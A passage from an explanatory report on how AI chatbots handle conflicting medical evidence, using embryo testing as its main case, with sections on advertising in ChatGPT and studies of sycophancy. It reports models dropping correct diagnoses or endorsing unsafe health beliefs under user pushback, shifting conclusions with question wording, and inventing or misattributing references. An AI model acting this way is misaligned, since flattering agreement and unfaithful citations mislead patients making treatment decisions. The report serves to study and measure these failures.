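| Severe male infertility trial | 450 couples | Birth, up to three transfers | 60.4% | 60.9% |
| Beebeejaun and colleagues | 100 women aged 35–42 | Birth, up to three transfers | 72% | 52% |
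| Huang and colleagues (fluid test) | 1,189 women aged 35–42 | Birth, first transfer | 37.0% | 35.5% |

These trials make it unlikely that testing greatly increases births for younger women with several good embryos. For women over 35, the only trial of the current cell test on a full batch of embryos is too small to show whether testing increases births.

### Why other studies look more favourable

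Observational studies tend to give better results for PGT-A than randomised trials do. The meta-analysis *Does pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy at the blastocyst stage improve live birth rate?* found 1.08 times as many pregnancies per transfer with testing in randomised trials and 1.38 times as many in observational studies. Both figures are calculated per transfer, which makes testing look more effective.

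US registry figures look more impressive still. These are the shares of transferred embryos that implanted and of pregnancies that miscarried, as the American Society for Reproductive Medicine gives them:

| Age | Implanted, tested | Implanted, untested | Miscarried, tested | Miscarried, untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 62.7% | 54.0% | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| 38–40 | 59.5% | 30.0% | 13.6% | 27.7% |
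| 43 and over | 53.7% | 7.4% | 18.3% | 51.5% |

Testing seems almost to cancel the effect of age partly because the tested columns leave out every woman who had no normal embryo to transfer, a large group among women of 43. Women who choose testing may also have better prospects to begin with, because a woman with only one or two embryos has less reason to pay for it. Registry studies often can't adjust for this. *Analysis of IVF live birth outcomes with and without preimplantation genetic testing* (Sanders, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) compared 2,464 tested cycles with others in UK records and adjusted only for the women's age. The paper lists CooperGenomics, a genetic testing company, among its affiliations.

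In their review *Conflicting Conclusions in PGT-A*, Pasotti, Petersen and colleagues (2026) grouped 11 studies by the denominator they used, to show how much it matters. In the seven that reported births per transfer, the birth rate was 1.21 times as high with testing as without (95% interval 1.05 to 1.40). In the four they classed as reporting births per cycle or per egg collection, it was 1.04 times as high (0.91 to 1.18), which is compatible with no difference.

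That conclusion is sound, but two of the four entries behind it appear to be wrong. The review lists the Yan trial as 382 births among 576 tested women and 369 among 594 untested women. The trial had 606 women in each group, with 468 births in the tested group and 496 in the untested group. The review's numbers look like births after a first transfer, counted only among women who had a transfer, which is the denominator the review warns against. Its numbers for the STAR trial match only the women under 35, and they count pregnancies, not births. Replacing both entries with the trials' main results per woman changes the pooled ratio from 1.04 to about 0.99. The answer is still "no clear difference", but a chatbot that summarised only the abstract could not have noticed the problem.

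### What regulators and fertility societies advise

The HFEA (Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority) rates add-ons by colour, with a separate rating for each outcome and sometimes for each group of patients:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Good evidence that it improves the outcome |
| Yellow | Good studies conflict |
| Grey | Too little good evidence to give a rating |
| Black | Good evidence that it has no effect |
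| Red | Possible safety concerns, or it may make treatment less effective |

The fertility regulator, HFEA, gives PGT-A four ratings. For most patients, the test is rated red for improving the chance of having a baby and green for reducing the chance of miscarriage. For older women, it is rated grey on both. A patient who hears only that the regulator rates PGT-A "red", or only that it rates it "green", could be misled even though the statement is true.

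NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, gives similar advice on births, but without relying on the Yan trial. *Pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy as a fertility treatment add-on* (NICE, 2026) explains that the red rating was based mainly on that trial. NICE's committee set the trial aside because the laboratories had tested fewer than half of the available embryos. The committee still recommended against offering PGT-A to raise birth rates, because the remaining evidence showed no clear benefit and the test can reduce the number of usable embryos.

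The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology also advises against routine use, according to NICE. The American society does too, though it thinks testing may help older women, especially those who still produce many eggs.

These bodies disagree more about miscarriage. NICE considers the effect uncertain, arguing that the 95% intervals in the studies behind the green rating all included no effect. That doesn't match the published Yan trial, which found a reduction of 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.5, although the researchers caution that they did not adjust for testing many outcomes. The University of Melbourne's *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy (PGT-A testing) in IVF*, an evidence summary updated in January 2026, concludes that PGT-A does reduce miscarriage but that its effect on the overall chance of a baby is unclear. The Melbourne reading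 seems better, particularly now that the Huang trial has found a similar reduction with the fluid test. NICE's committee also knew of newer evidence that might show a benefit.

### How the answer changes with the patient

Age matters because the share of embryos that are normal falls with age. In the Yan trial, where the average age was 29, about 70% of embryos were normal. Beebeejaun and colleagues note that by 42 the share can be 20% or less. A calculation for three invented patients shows how this affects the value of testing. It assumes that the test is perfect, that abnormal embryos never lead to a birth, and that without testing the clinic transfers embryos in random order until it reaches a normal one.

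| Patient | Chance of at least one normal embryo | Abnormal transfers avoided, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 29, six embryos, 70% normal | Over 99% | 0.4 |
| Aged 42, eight embryos, 20% normal | 83% | 3.3 |
| Aged 42, two embryos, 20% normal | 36% | 1.4 |

The 29-year-old gains little from testing, because her first transfer will probably use a normal embryo anyway. The 42-year-old with eight embryos could avoid several failed transfers or miscarriages, and at her age the months saved may matter. The woman with two embryos will probably learn that she has nothing to transfer. That could spare her some distress and delay, but a wrong result would also harm her most, because she could lose her only viable embryo.

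The trials provide little evidence about women in her position, because they mostly enrolled women with several embryos. In London, 38 women who had agreed to take part could not be randomised because they had too few good embryos or none. Only three of them had a baby.

A history of miscarriage makes the question harder, partly because studies use different comparisons. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Improves Cumulative Live Birth Rate*, studied 1,039 couples with repeated miscarriages who were all having assisted reproduction, and their results favoured testing. Another observational study, *PGT-A versus expectant management for fertile patients with recurrent pregnancy loss*, looked at couples who could conceive without help. Among 71 matched pairs, 52.1% of those who chose IVF with testing conceived within 12 months and went on to have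 the baby, compared with 81.7% of those who kept trying naturally. After five years the two groups had similar birth rates. Both studies could be right, because testing might help couples who need IVF anyway, while starting IVF just to get the test could delay pregnancy for fertile couples.

For women whose embryos have repeatedly failed to implant, the meta-analysis *Does preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy improve live birth rate* (2026) found more births with testing, both per transfer and per cycle, but it recommends further research before clinics recommend the test routinely. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concludes that the evidence is against routine testing of embryos from donor eggs, which usually come from young women.

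NICE describes a 2017 economic model in which testing cost about £81,000 for each miscarriage avoided and led to slightly fewer births. Based on a 2022 model, testing might be good value for women over 40 if clinics discarded only the clearly abnormal embryos. NICE found serious limitations in both models. HFEA suggests that couples paying for their own treatment consider whether the money would be better spent on more cycles of ordinary IVF.

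So a 29-year-old with six good embryos could reasonably hear that PGT-A is unlikely to improve her chance of a baby but may slightly lower her risk of miscarriage. A 42-year-old with eight embryos should hear that testing may save her time and spare her failed transfers, but that no one has shown it gives women like her more babies.

### Where a chatbot could go wrong

A chatbot could reach a bad answer here while citing only real studies:

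- If someone asks whether PGT-A "works", it may answer for one outcome without saying which. The evidence is better for miscarriage than for births.
- Its search may turn up clinic websites and the London press release but miss the Huang trial, which appeared in September 2026.
- It may report STAR as "50% against 46%" and leave out the women who never reached a transfer, or describe pregnancies at 20 weeks as births.
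- When it weighs the studies, it may be swayed by numbers. In the Pasotti review, the per-transfer studies outnumber the others by seven to four, and the registries contain far more patients than any trial.
- It may state the wrong degree of confidence, for example by treating a grey rating as proof of no effect or the London pilot as proof of benefit.
- It may apply the Yan trial, with its average age of 29, to a woman of 41.

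A patient can guard against several of these errors by asking a more specific question: "Of 100 women my age with about as many embryos as I have, how many would have a baby with testing, and how many without?" For many women over 35, no good trial provides those two numbers, so a chatbot that gives them should be able to show where they came from.

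## What a dispassionate answer is

A dispassionate answer depends on the evidence and the patient's situation, not on how the patient asks. Researchers can test a chatbot for this by giving it the same studies and the same patient, changing only how the question is asked, and checking whether its conclusion changes.

Take a woman who asks whether to have her IVF embryos tested. Some of what she might say should affect the answer, and some should not:

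| What changes | What should change in the answer |
|---|---|
| A large new trial appears | The estimates, and perhaps the recommendation |
| She is 42, not 29 | The estimates, and perhaps the recommendation |
| She says that avoiding another miscarriage matters most to her | The recommendation, but not the estimates |
| She asks "Does it fail?" instead of "Does it work?" | Nothing |
| She mentions a friend who had a baby after testing | Nothing |
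| She objects for the third time without adding any facts | Nothing |

The miscarriage row is the easiest to get wrong. A chatbot has good reason to give miscarriage more weight in its recommendation because she fears having another, but it should not report a bigger reduction in miscarriages than the trials found.

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on two tries. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the wording mattered. To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to compare how often answers conflict when the wording stays the same with how often they conflict when it changes. If 20% of pairs conflict with identical wording and 30% with reversed wording, the wording accounts for 10 percentage points.

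### What people confuse with dispassion

A dispassionate chatbot can be wrong. For example, it may give everyone the same outdated answer if its training data ended before an important trial came out. A chatbot that isn't dispassionate can also give a correct answer by agreeing with a user who happens to be right. Most accuracy tests can't detect this because they use neutral questions and never vary what the user believes.

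Tone is also a separate matter. A chatbot can gently tell a frightened patient that a treatment doesn't work, or recommend a useless one in the flat style of a textbook. But training may link tone and conclusions. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) cites research in which models trained to be warmer endorsed people's false beliefs more often. Kindness alone is no reason to distrust an answer, but a company that trains a chatbot for warmth should check that its conclusions haven't changed.

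When the evidence is lopsided, a dispassionate answer doesn't give both sides equal space, because that would be false balance. Telling a 29-year-old with six good embryos that "some studies favour testing and others don't" would leave out that the trials make a large increase in births unlikely. A chatbot that called the evidence mixed on every question would be impossible to sway, but it would fail the test of dispassion because its answer would never change with the evidence.

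An answer that says only "Ask your doctor" fails for the same reason. A dispassionate chatbot can recommend against paying for a test, as long as it would have given the woman the same advice if she had sounded hopeful.

### The argument that chatbots have no stake

There is a simple argument that chatbots should be better than people at weighing conflicting research dispassionately. A fertility clinic makes money when a patient agrees to embryo testing, but a chatbot earns no fee from a patient's choice of treatment, has no fear of lawsuits and has no reputation to protect. On this argument, it has no motive to favour one answer, so its answer will follow the evidence.

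The software itself collects no fee, but the company behind it has commercial interests, and training can make a model more likely to give pleasing answers even if it has nothing to gain from them. The weakest step in the argument is the last, which assumes that a source with no motive must be accurate, when even a bathroom scale can be two kilos out.

### Advertising and other commercial interests

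OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" two years earlier. It links his change of mind to internal forecasts of a $14 billion loss. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

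OpenAI has loosened its rules on advertising and health since the launch. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) originally ruled out all ads near health topics. In April, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical advice, though it still keeps them out of sensitive ones. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that no ads appear near "personal health conversations". OpenAI's *Ad policies* allow healthcare companies to advertise on a limited basis if OpenAI approves them first.

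It is hard to tell where a personal health conversation begins. Someone who asks which local clinics offer embryo testing is both shopping and making a medical decision. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of commercial healthcare prompts in a test by SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, compared with 2.64% for Google's AI Mode.

Hospitals are now also buying ads on ChatGPT. Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, reports that a marketing company has started running such campaigns for American hospitals, beginning with cardiology at an academic medical centre. The company plans the campaigns partly around which departments a hospital wants to grow.

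OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Labeled ads appear below the answer, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate software for choosing them. If the separation works as described, a clinic can't buy a more favorable summary of a trial. But the patient will still read the clinic's offer along with the summary if the clinic places an ad there, even when the summary is unenthusiastic.

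Outsiders could check part of OpenAI's claim. Free users can turn ads off if they accept lower usage limits, so researchers could ask the same health questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the conclusions. This would detect a direct effect of ads on the answers, but it would miss a company gradually coming to prefer models that bring people back. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent, but any company that sells subscriptions or ads needs its users to return, and many people would rather return to a chatbot that agrees with them.

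### What human advisers stand to gain

Doctors, clinics and guideline panels also have a stake, often in the treatment the patient is asking about. A clinic that advises a couple to skip embryo testing, for example, loses a sale. The share of American IVF cycles that included the test roughly tripled in the five years to 2019, the year the STAR trial found no overall benefit. Money may not be the whole explanation, because patients also ask for the test and its success rates per transfer look impressive.

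Guideline authors don't usually sell to the reader, which should make guidelines a safeguard, but some have financial ties to the companies whose products they judge. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020) pooled four studies of guidelines. Guidelines whose authors had conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to favour the treatment, but the 95% interval, 0.93 to 1.69, includes no difference. When the researchers added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the ratio stayed the same and the interval narrowed to between 1.09 and 1.44. These results are consistent with a modest bias, but also with companies hiring experts who already liked their drugs.

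A chatbot may well be less biased than a clinic about whether a patient should buy what the clinic sells. This is an advantage for someone considering a fertility add-on, but it matters less to a patient whose doctor gains little from the decision either way.

Having something to lose can also make an adviser more careful. A doctor who gives reckless advice could be sued or lose their medical licence. Patients can ask who pays their doctor, or get a second opinion from one who doesn't offer the treatment. It is harder to find out what a company rewarded when it trained a chatbot.

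### Training that rewards agreement

Developers usually refine a chatbot with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that this second model scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views, the chatbot learns to agree with users. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* similarly explains sycophancy as helpfulness taken too far, because assuming that the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. Manoranjan and colleagues cite several studies in which the second model did reward agreement.

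This can happen even when a model has the information needed to recognise the error. *When helpfulness backfires* describes models that had this information but still went along with illogical requests for drug information and produced false statements.

A clinic's financial interest biases its advice to every patient towards the treatment it sells, whereas a sycophantic chatbot biases its advice towards what each patient already believes. Given the same evidence, the chatbot could encourage one woman to buy embryo testing and another to refuse it. These errors might cancel out when averaged over many patients, but each woman would still have received biased advice.

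#### Wrong beliefs about a diagnosis

The October 2026 study by Manoranjan and colleagues covers the newest models. The researchers gave nine models 1,391 written cases and asked them for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. An AI system playing the patient then pushed back over three messages without adding any symptoms. In some conversations the patient named a plausible but wrong disease, and in others an unrelated disease, an unaffected organ or a disease the researchers had made up.

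On average, the models ended up putting the patient's wrong diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which the researchers chose because they power the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, did so in 10.7% and 15.7% of the plausible cases. But the models also switched to diagnoses that neither side had suggested at first:

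| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient named a plausible wrong one | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical version of Gemma) | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

When a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the model changed its leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. It did so most often, in 85.7% of conversations, when the patient claimed to have a rare condition and a history of being dismissed by doctors. In 43.0% of those conversations, it adopted the patient's theory. Joe Riley, who believed he had a rare complication of his leukaemia, was in a similar position.

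Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because the first diagnosis was often wrong in the harder cases. But on the easier, exam-style cases, every model became less accurate after the pushback. The two free-tier models lost about 12 percentage points when the patient's wrong diagnosis was plausible. Some answers were also unstable without pushback. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most confidently after only neutral follow-up questions.

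These results are a limited guide to treatment decisions. The patients were simulated, and the task was diagnosis. The researchers also switched off the features that let models reason at length, and they didn't test the companies' strongest models.

#### Pressure over treatments

The evidence on treatment is more encouraging, at least for leading models. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 200 invented cases where all the models had initially got the treatment right. Nine personas then challenged that answer. The models gave in 7.1% of the time overall, ranging from 2.4% for the best model to 15.3% for the worst.

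Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, got far worse results when they put more pressure on 20 models, most of them smaller or older. They wrote 600 conversations in which someone defends an unsafe belief about a medicine, home treatment or symptom. The person asks a question, then appeals in turn to their own experience, to friends and family, and to articles or videos, before demanding agreement.

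| Message | Answers that supported the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| First question | 5.9% |
| Personal experience | 58.5% |
| Friends and family | 39.0% |
| Articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| Demand for agreement | 75.7% |

The models mostly had the information to answer safely, since they gave the safe answer when first asked. Many answers midway through the conversations were too vague to classify, which makes the dip in unsafe answers there less reassuring. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, but it still supported the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its answers and at least once in half of its conversations.

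In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of the challenge in a much larger experiment. They ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, using 500 medical questions and a false claim for each. The models endorsed the false claim 2.5% of the time when it came with the question, and 7.0% of the time when the user raised it after a correct answer.

Invented sources made models more likely to accept a false claim when it came with the question, but less likely when it came as a challenge after they had answered. This may be because models spent more of their written reasoning examining the user's claim when they had already answered. They still accepted false claims backed by invented sources more often after answering (roughly 6% of the time) than when the claim came with the question (about 3%).

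No single percentage can describe how sycophantic a model is, because the result depends heavily on the test. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave in to 0.4% of the later challenges in Ping and colleagues' experiment. In Joy and Farhan's experiment, it supported the unsafe belief in 34.9% of its answers. Joy and Farhan applied four rounds of pressure instead of one, and they counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the belief at all, even with warnings.

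Rankings also vary between tests. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026) found Gemini models the most resistant to pushback, followed by OpenAI's and then Claude, but Claude did better than OpenAI's model in the October test. The tests used different versions of the models, so neither ranking is a good basis for a patient's choice of chatbot.

All these experiments used questions with an accepted answer. A chatbot may well drift more easily towards the answer the person wants when studies conflict, but *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* found models easier to sway on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous cases. None of the three experiments with the most detailed results tested doctors on the same conversations, and doctors can also give way to an insistent patient.

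### Bias without a motive

An answer can also be biased when nobody is pressing for a particular conclusion. The published research a model learns from leans towards the results that sponsors prefer, and the order in which software supplies documents can affect which ones the model relies on. The wording of a question can affect the answer too, even when the question expresses no firm belief.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in a setting close to this report's topic. They collected the abstracts of the trials in 368 Cochrane reviews, about five per review. They wrote pairs of questions about the same treatment, one positive and one negative, such as "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" and "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" Other pairs were about safety or cost, or mentioned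 what a relative, a doctor or another AI had said.

Eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several smaller open models, answered the questions. Each model received the same abstracts for both versions, so a difference between the answers couldn't come from a different search. There were 6,614 pairs.

To compare the answers, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify whether each one implied that the outcome with the treatment was higher than, lower than or the same as in the comparison group, or was uncertain. Two answers agreed if they fell into the same category. As a baseline, they also asked each model the positive question twice.

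| Comparison | Same question twice | Opposite wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Four-message conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |

Each figure is the share of pairs that agreed. Opposite wording reduced agreement in all eight models. In the researchers' regression, the coefficient for opposite wording was −0.219, so the odds of agreement were about 20% lower than with identical wording. With so many pairs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

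About 24 in 100 pairs of answers conflicted even when the question was exactly the same, and opposite wording added only about four more. For a patient who asks once, random variation between answers is therefore a bigger risk than a badly phrased question. She would not notice either kind of disagreement, because the answers looked alike. Pairs with opposite wording cited nearly the same studies and used nearly the same language as pairs with identical wording.

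The exact numbers are uncertain because an AI judged the answers, and Yun and colleagues did not systematically check its verdicts against human ones. On a harder test of reading medical evidence, the AI judge chose the right category about two-thirds of the time. Random errors in its verdicts would make repeated answers look less consistent than they were and the wording effect look smaller. If negative phrasing in the answers caused errors, the wording effect would look too large.

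The design also doesn't show how the wording affected the answers. The researchers never asked a model the negative question twice, so they can't rule out that awkward phrasings such as "How ineffective is it?" simply produce more erratic answers. Agreement rates also don't show whether the conclusions moved towards the asker's view. Sycophancy is a plausible explanation for the result, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

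The longer conversations come closer to showing persuasion. The person first asked how effective or ineffective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked the chatbot to confirm their decision, and thanked it for advice it may not have given. The gap between identical and opposite conversations generally widened as they went on, except with GPT-5.1 and one small medical model.

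Plain language didn't make the problem worse, although Yun and colleagues had expected it to. They simplified 726 of the pairs, for example by changing "uterine carcinosarcoma" to "womb cancer". Agreement fell from 75.5% to 71.9% with plain wording, and from 76.1% to 71.5% with the technical versions of those questions. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. This is good news for people who don't know the medical terms, but only once the software has found the right studies. In ordinary use, a question about womb cancer may retrieve different documents from one about uterine carcinosarcoma, and a question about why a treatment fails may retrieve studies in which it failed.

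### Questions that assume something false

Some questions contain a factual mistake rather than a slant. A woman might ask which clinic is best at embryo testing, "since it doubles the chance of a baby". A chatbot could answer with an accurate list of good clinics, but that would leave her false belief in place and bring her no closer to a sound decision.

*Cancer-Myth* (2025) measured how often models correct such assumptions. Three cancer doctors found the models' answers to ordinary questions from cancer patients generally accurate, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 4.13 out of 5. The researchers also tested models on 585 questions that each contained a false assumption. No model tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected the assumption in more than 30% of them. More elaborate medical systems built on such models also missed the errors.

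The researchers designed the questions to be difficult, so the result doesn't mean that chatbots miss 70% of the mistakes patients really make. The models are also several generations old. Yun and colleagues, citing the same work a year later, put the correction rate for leading models at less than half, so newer models may have done somewhat better. Models that scored high for accuracy on ordinary questions could still miss a false premise.

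### Which fixes have worked

Researchers have tried several remedies for sycophancy. The ones below helped, but none came close to solving the problem:

| Fix | What the researchers counted | Without the fix | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to be sycophantic (Joy and Farhan) | Answers that supported an unsafe belief | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Same instruction | Conversations with at least one such answer | 92.9% | 77.8% |
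| Correct answer supplied, false claim in first message (Ping and colleagues) | Answers that endorsed the claim | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Correct answer supplied, false claim as a later challenge (Ping and colleagues) | Answers that gave in | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Extra medical training (Manoranjan and colleagues) | Changes of leading diagnosis | 79.2% | 48.3% |

The results for supplying the correct answer matter for retrieval, which relies on the same idea. Giving a model the right document helps a good deal when the false claim comes with the question, but much less once the user is arguing. The models in that experiment sometimes abandoned the verified answer they had been given.

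Larger models tend to resist pressure to change their answers better than smaller ones, but who developed a model matters more than its size. In the diagnosis study, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) changed its answer less often than a Llama model with 70 billion.

Letting a model reason before it answers has had mixed effects. Joy and Farhan found that it delayed the first unsafe answer by an average of 1.8 messages in one model and brought it forward by 0.4 in another. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, found that reasoning models scored well on neutral questions but often used their reasoning to justify a wrong suggestion when it came with a claim of authority. The effect may depend on what the model reasons about. Ping and colleagues examined two models that had already answered correctly. When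 a model spent over 40% of its reasoning reconsidering its earlier answer, it gave in about 77% of the time, compared with under 2% when it did little reconsidering. This doesn't prove that reconsidering caused the reversals, since a model already likely to change its answer might reconsider it more.

Warning users about sycophancy does not seem to be enough. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which such warnings changed what people thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them.

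Yun and colleagues did not test a fix, but a patient can use their method. She can ask whether a treatment works in one conversation and whether it fails in a new one, without giving her own opinion in either. If the conclusions conflict, the answer is unstable, whatever the cause. Matching conclusions could still be wrong, because the chatbot could have misread the studies both times.

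## Reporting what each study found

A chatbot reports a study faithfully if everything it says about the study matches what the researchers did and found. It can faithfully report a wrong finding from a badly run study. It can also say something true about a treatment but unfaithfully credit it to a study that never tested that treatment.

Most unfaithful reports contain one of four errors. Three of these examples concern embryo testing, and two of them misuse the Yan trial, which enrolled women aged 20 to 37 with at least three good embryos:

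| Error | Example | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Citing a trial of embryo testing that no one ran | Search for the title |
| Real reference that doesn't support the claim | Citing the Yan trial for the claim that testing leads to more births | Read the results |
| Finding stretched too far | "Embryo testing prevents miscarriage", citing only the Yan trial | Compare the claim with who took part |
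| Spin repeated as fact | Calling a drug "at least as effective" as another because the abstract does, when the trial didn't establish that | Compare the abstract's conclusion with the main result |

Checking that a reference exists catches only the first error.

### Invented references

Librarians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center have answered clinicians' questions about medical research for more than 20 years, and their answers gave researchers a good standard for judging a chatbot. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025) put 216 of these questions to GPT-4 in spring 2024. The model answered from its training alone. It included all the key points from the librarians' answers for 83.3% of the questions, some of them for 16.2%, and none for one question.

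GPT-4 often supplied references the librarians hadn't asked for, and these were much worse than its answers. The librarians searched for 162 of them and found only 60. A model that answers from training alone has no list of papers to copy from, so it can produce a plausible author, journal and year for a paper that doesn't exist. An answer with an invented reference may still be correct, but the reader can't use that reference to check it. The 83.3% may overstate GPT-4's performance, because the librarians didn't check any facts GPT-4 added beyond their own answers.

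A more widely reported test makes chatbots look worse. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025. They judged half of the answers problematic, meaning that someone who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. They also requested references for 25 of the questions. According to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*, the chatbots supplied about 81% of the references requested, but the median completeness score was only 40%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

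The audit is a poor guide to current chatbots. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* that it tested Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The researchers also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem.

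Newer models with search invent fewer references, at least in short lists. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, researchers asked several tools, including ChatGPT-5, for papers on four cardiology topics. No tool invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented 17% of its references. All ten invented references came after the eleventh reference, and nine were on a new and broad topic for which the researchers had requested 22 papers. A chatbot asked for more papers than it can find may invent the rest, so patients have more reason to doubt a long list on a new treatment.

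*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every chatbot tested except OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians, invented citations. PubMed, a free database of medical papers, found 31 relevant papers that no other tool found, compared with 21 for Claude, the best chatbot on this measure. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated OpenEvidence's answers above those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for accuracy, quality of sources and ease of verification.

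*Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine chatbots on surgical information. Four of them, including ChatGPT-5, gave no references by default, but all nine gave them when asked.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a reference: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the person plans to do. A list of links usually shows only that the sources exist. The article describes SourceCheckup, a test of whether the sources that models cite for medical statements support those statements. Some answers with valid links were still not fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

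Cancer specialists found several examples of this in a blinded comparison. For Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, four models each summarised the evidence for six drug treatments, mostly for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Two haematologists rated the summaries:

| Model | Accuracy (out of 5) | Freedom from invented content (out of 4) | Ratings that called for only minimal editing |
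|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 3.92 | 4.00 | 66.7% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 3.17 | 3.25 | 16.7% |
| Llama | 1.92 | 1.92 | 8.3% |

Neither specialist found anything invented in Claude's six summaries, which is encouraging. But they noted that it often left out or played down the treatments' toxic effects. A patient could therefore read one of these summaries and not learn enough about the possible harms to decide whether to accept the treatment.

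The other models' answers contained mistakes about real trials. ChatGPT's summary of a four-drug combination for newly diagnosed myeloma cited the CASTOR trial, whose patients had cancer that had come back or stopped responding to treatment. It left out PERSEUS, a key trial of that combination in newly diagnosed patients. Llama's answer cited a trial to support the claim that one combination was as effective as another and easier to tolerate, but the trial had not shown better tolerability.

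A patient who looked up CASTOR would find a real myeloma trial in a respectable journal. She would notice the mistake only if she knew that "relapsed or refractory" describes people at a later stage of the disease, and that their results may not apply to a first treatment. She would be unlikely to notice that PERSEUS was missing unless she already knew about it.

Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025) saw this difference between experts and other readers in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*. In early 2025 they had deep research tools write reviews of their own field, which uses eye scans to detect disease elsewhere in the body. They gave the best reviews, from OpenAI's tool, to experts and non-experts. The non-experts struggled to distinguish them from human-written reviews. The experts also thought the reviews were sound on the whole, but they found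 references to papers that didn't exist and descriptions of trials that no one had run. These errors looked harmless to the non-experts. Joe Riley often read the papers his chatbot cited, but his scientific training was not in cancer.

Similar errors appear in a newer study, *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, in which researchers had a GPT model and a Gemini model draft updates to a guideline on a rare group of lymphomas. The GPT drafts contained 62 errors and the Gemini drafts 36. The GPT errors included 15 cases of misreported study data and 12 invented studies. When the drafts stated a specific trial result, Gemini was right in 20 of 23 cases and GPT in 16 of 26. Both models tended to describe modest effects as "practice-changing".

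Clinical guidelines also contain citation errors. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small language model to screen 57,000 guideline statements against the articles they cited, and human reviewers confirmed 32 cases in which the article contradicted the statement. The true number of errors is probably higher, because the reviewers could confirm only cases the model had flagged and counted only contradictions. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced fewer supported claims than human experts.

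### Findings stretched too far

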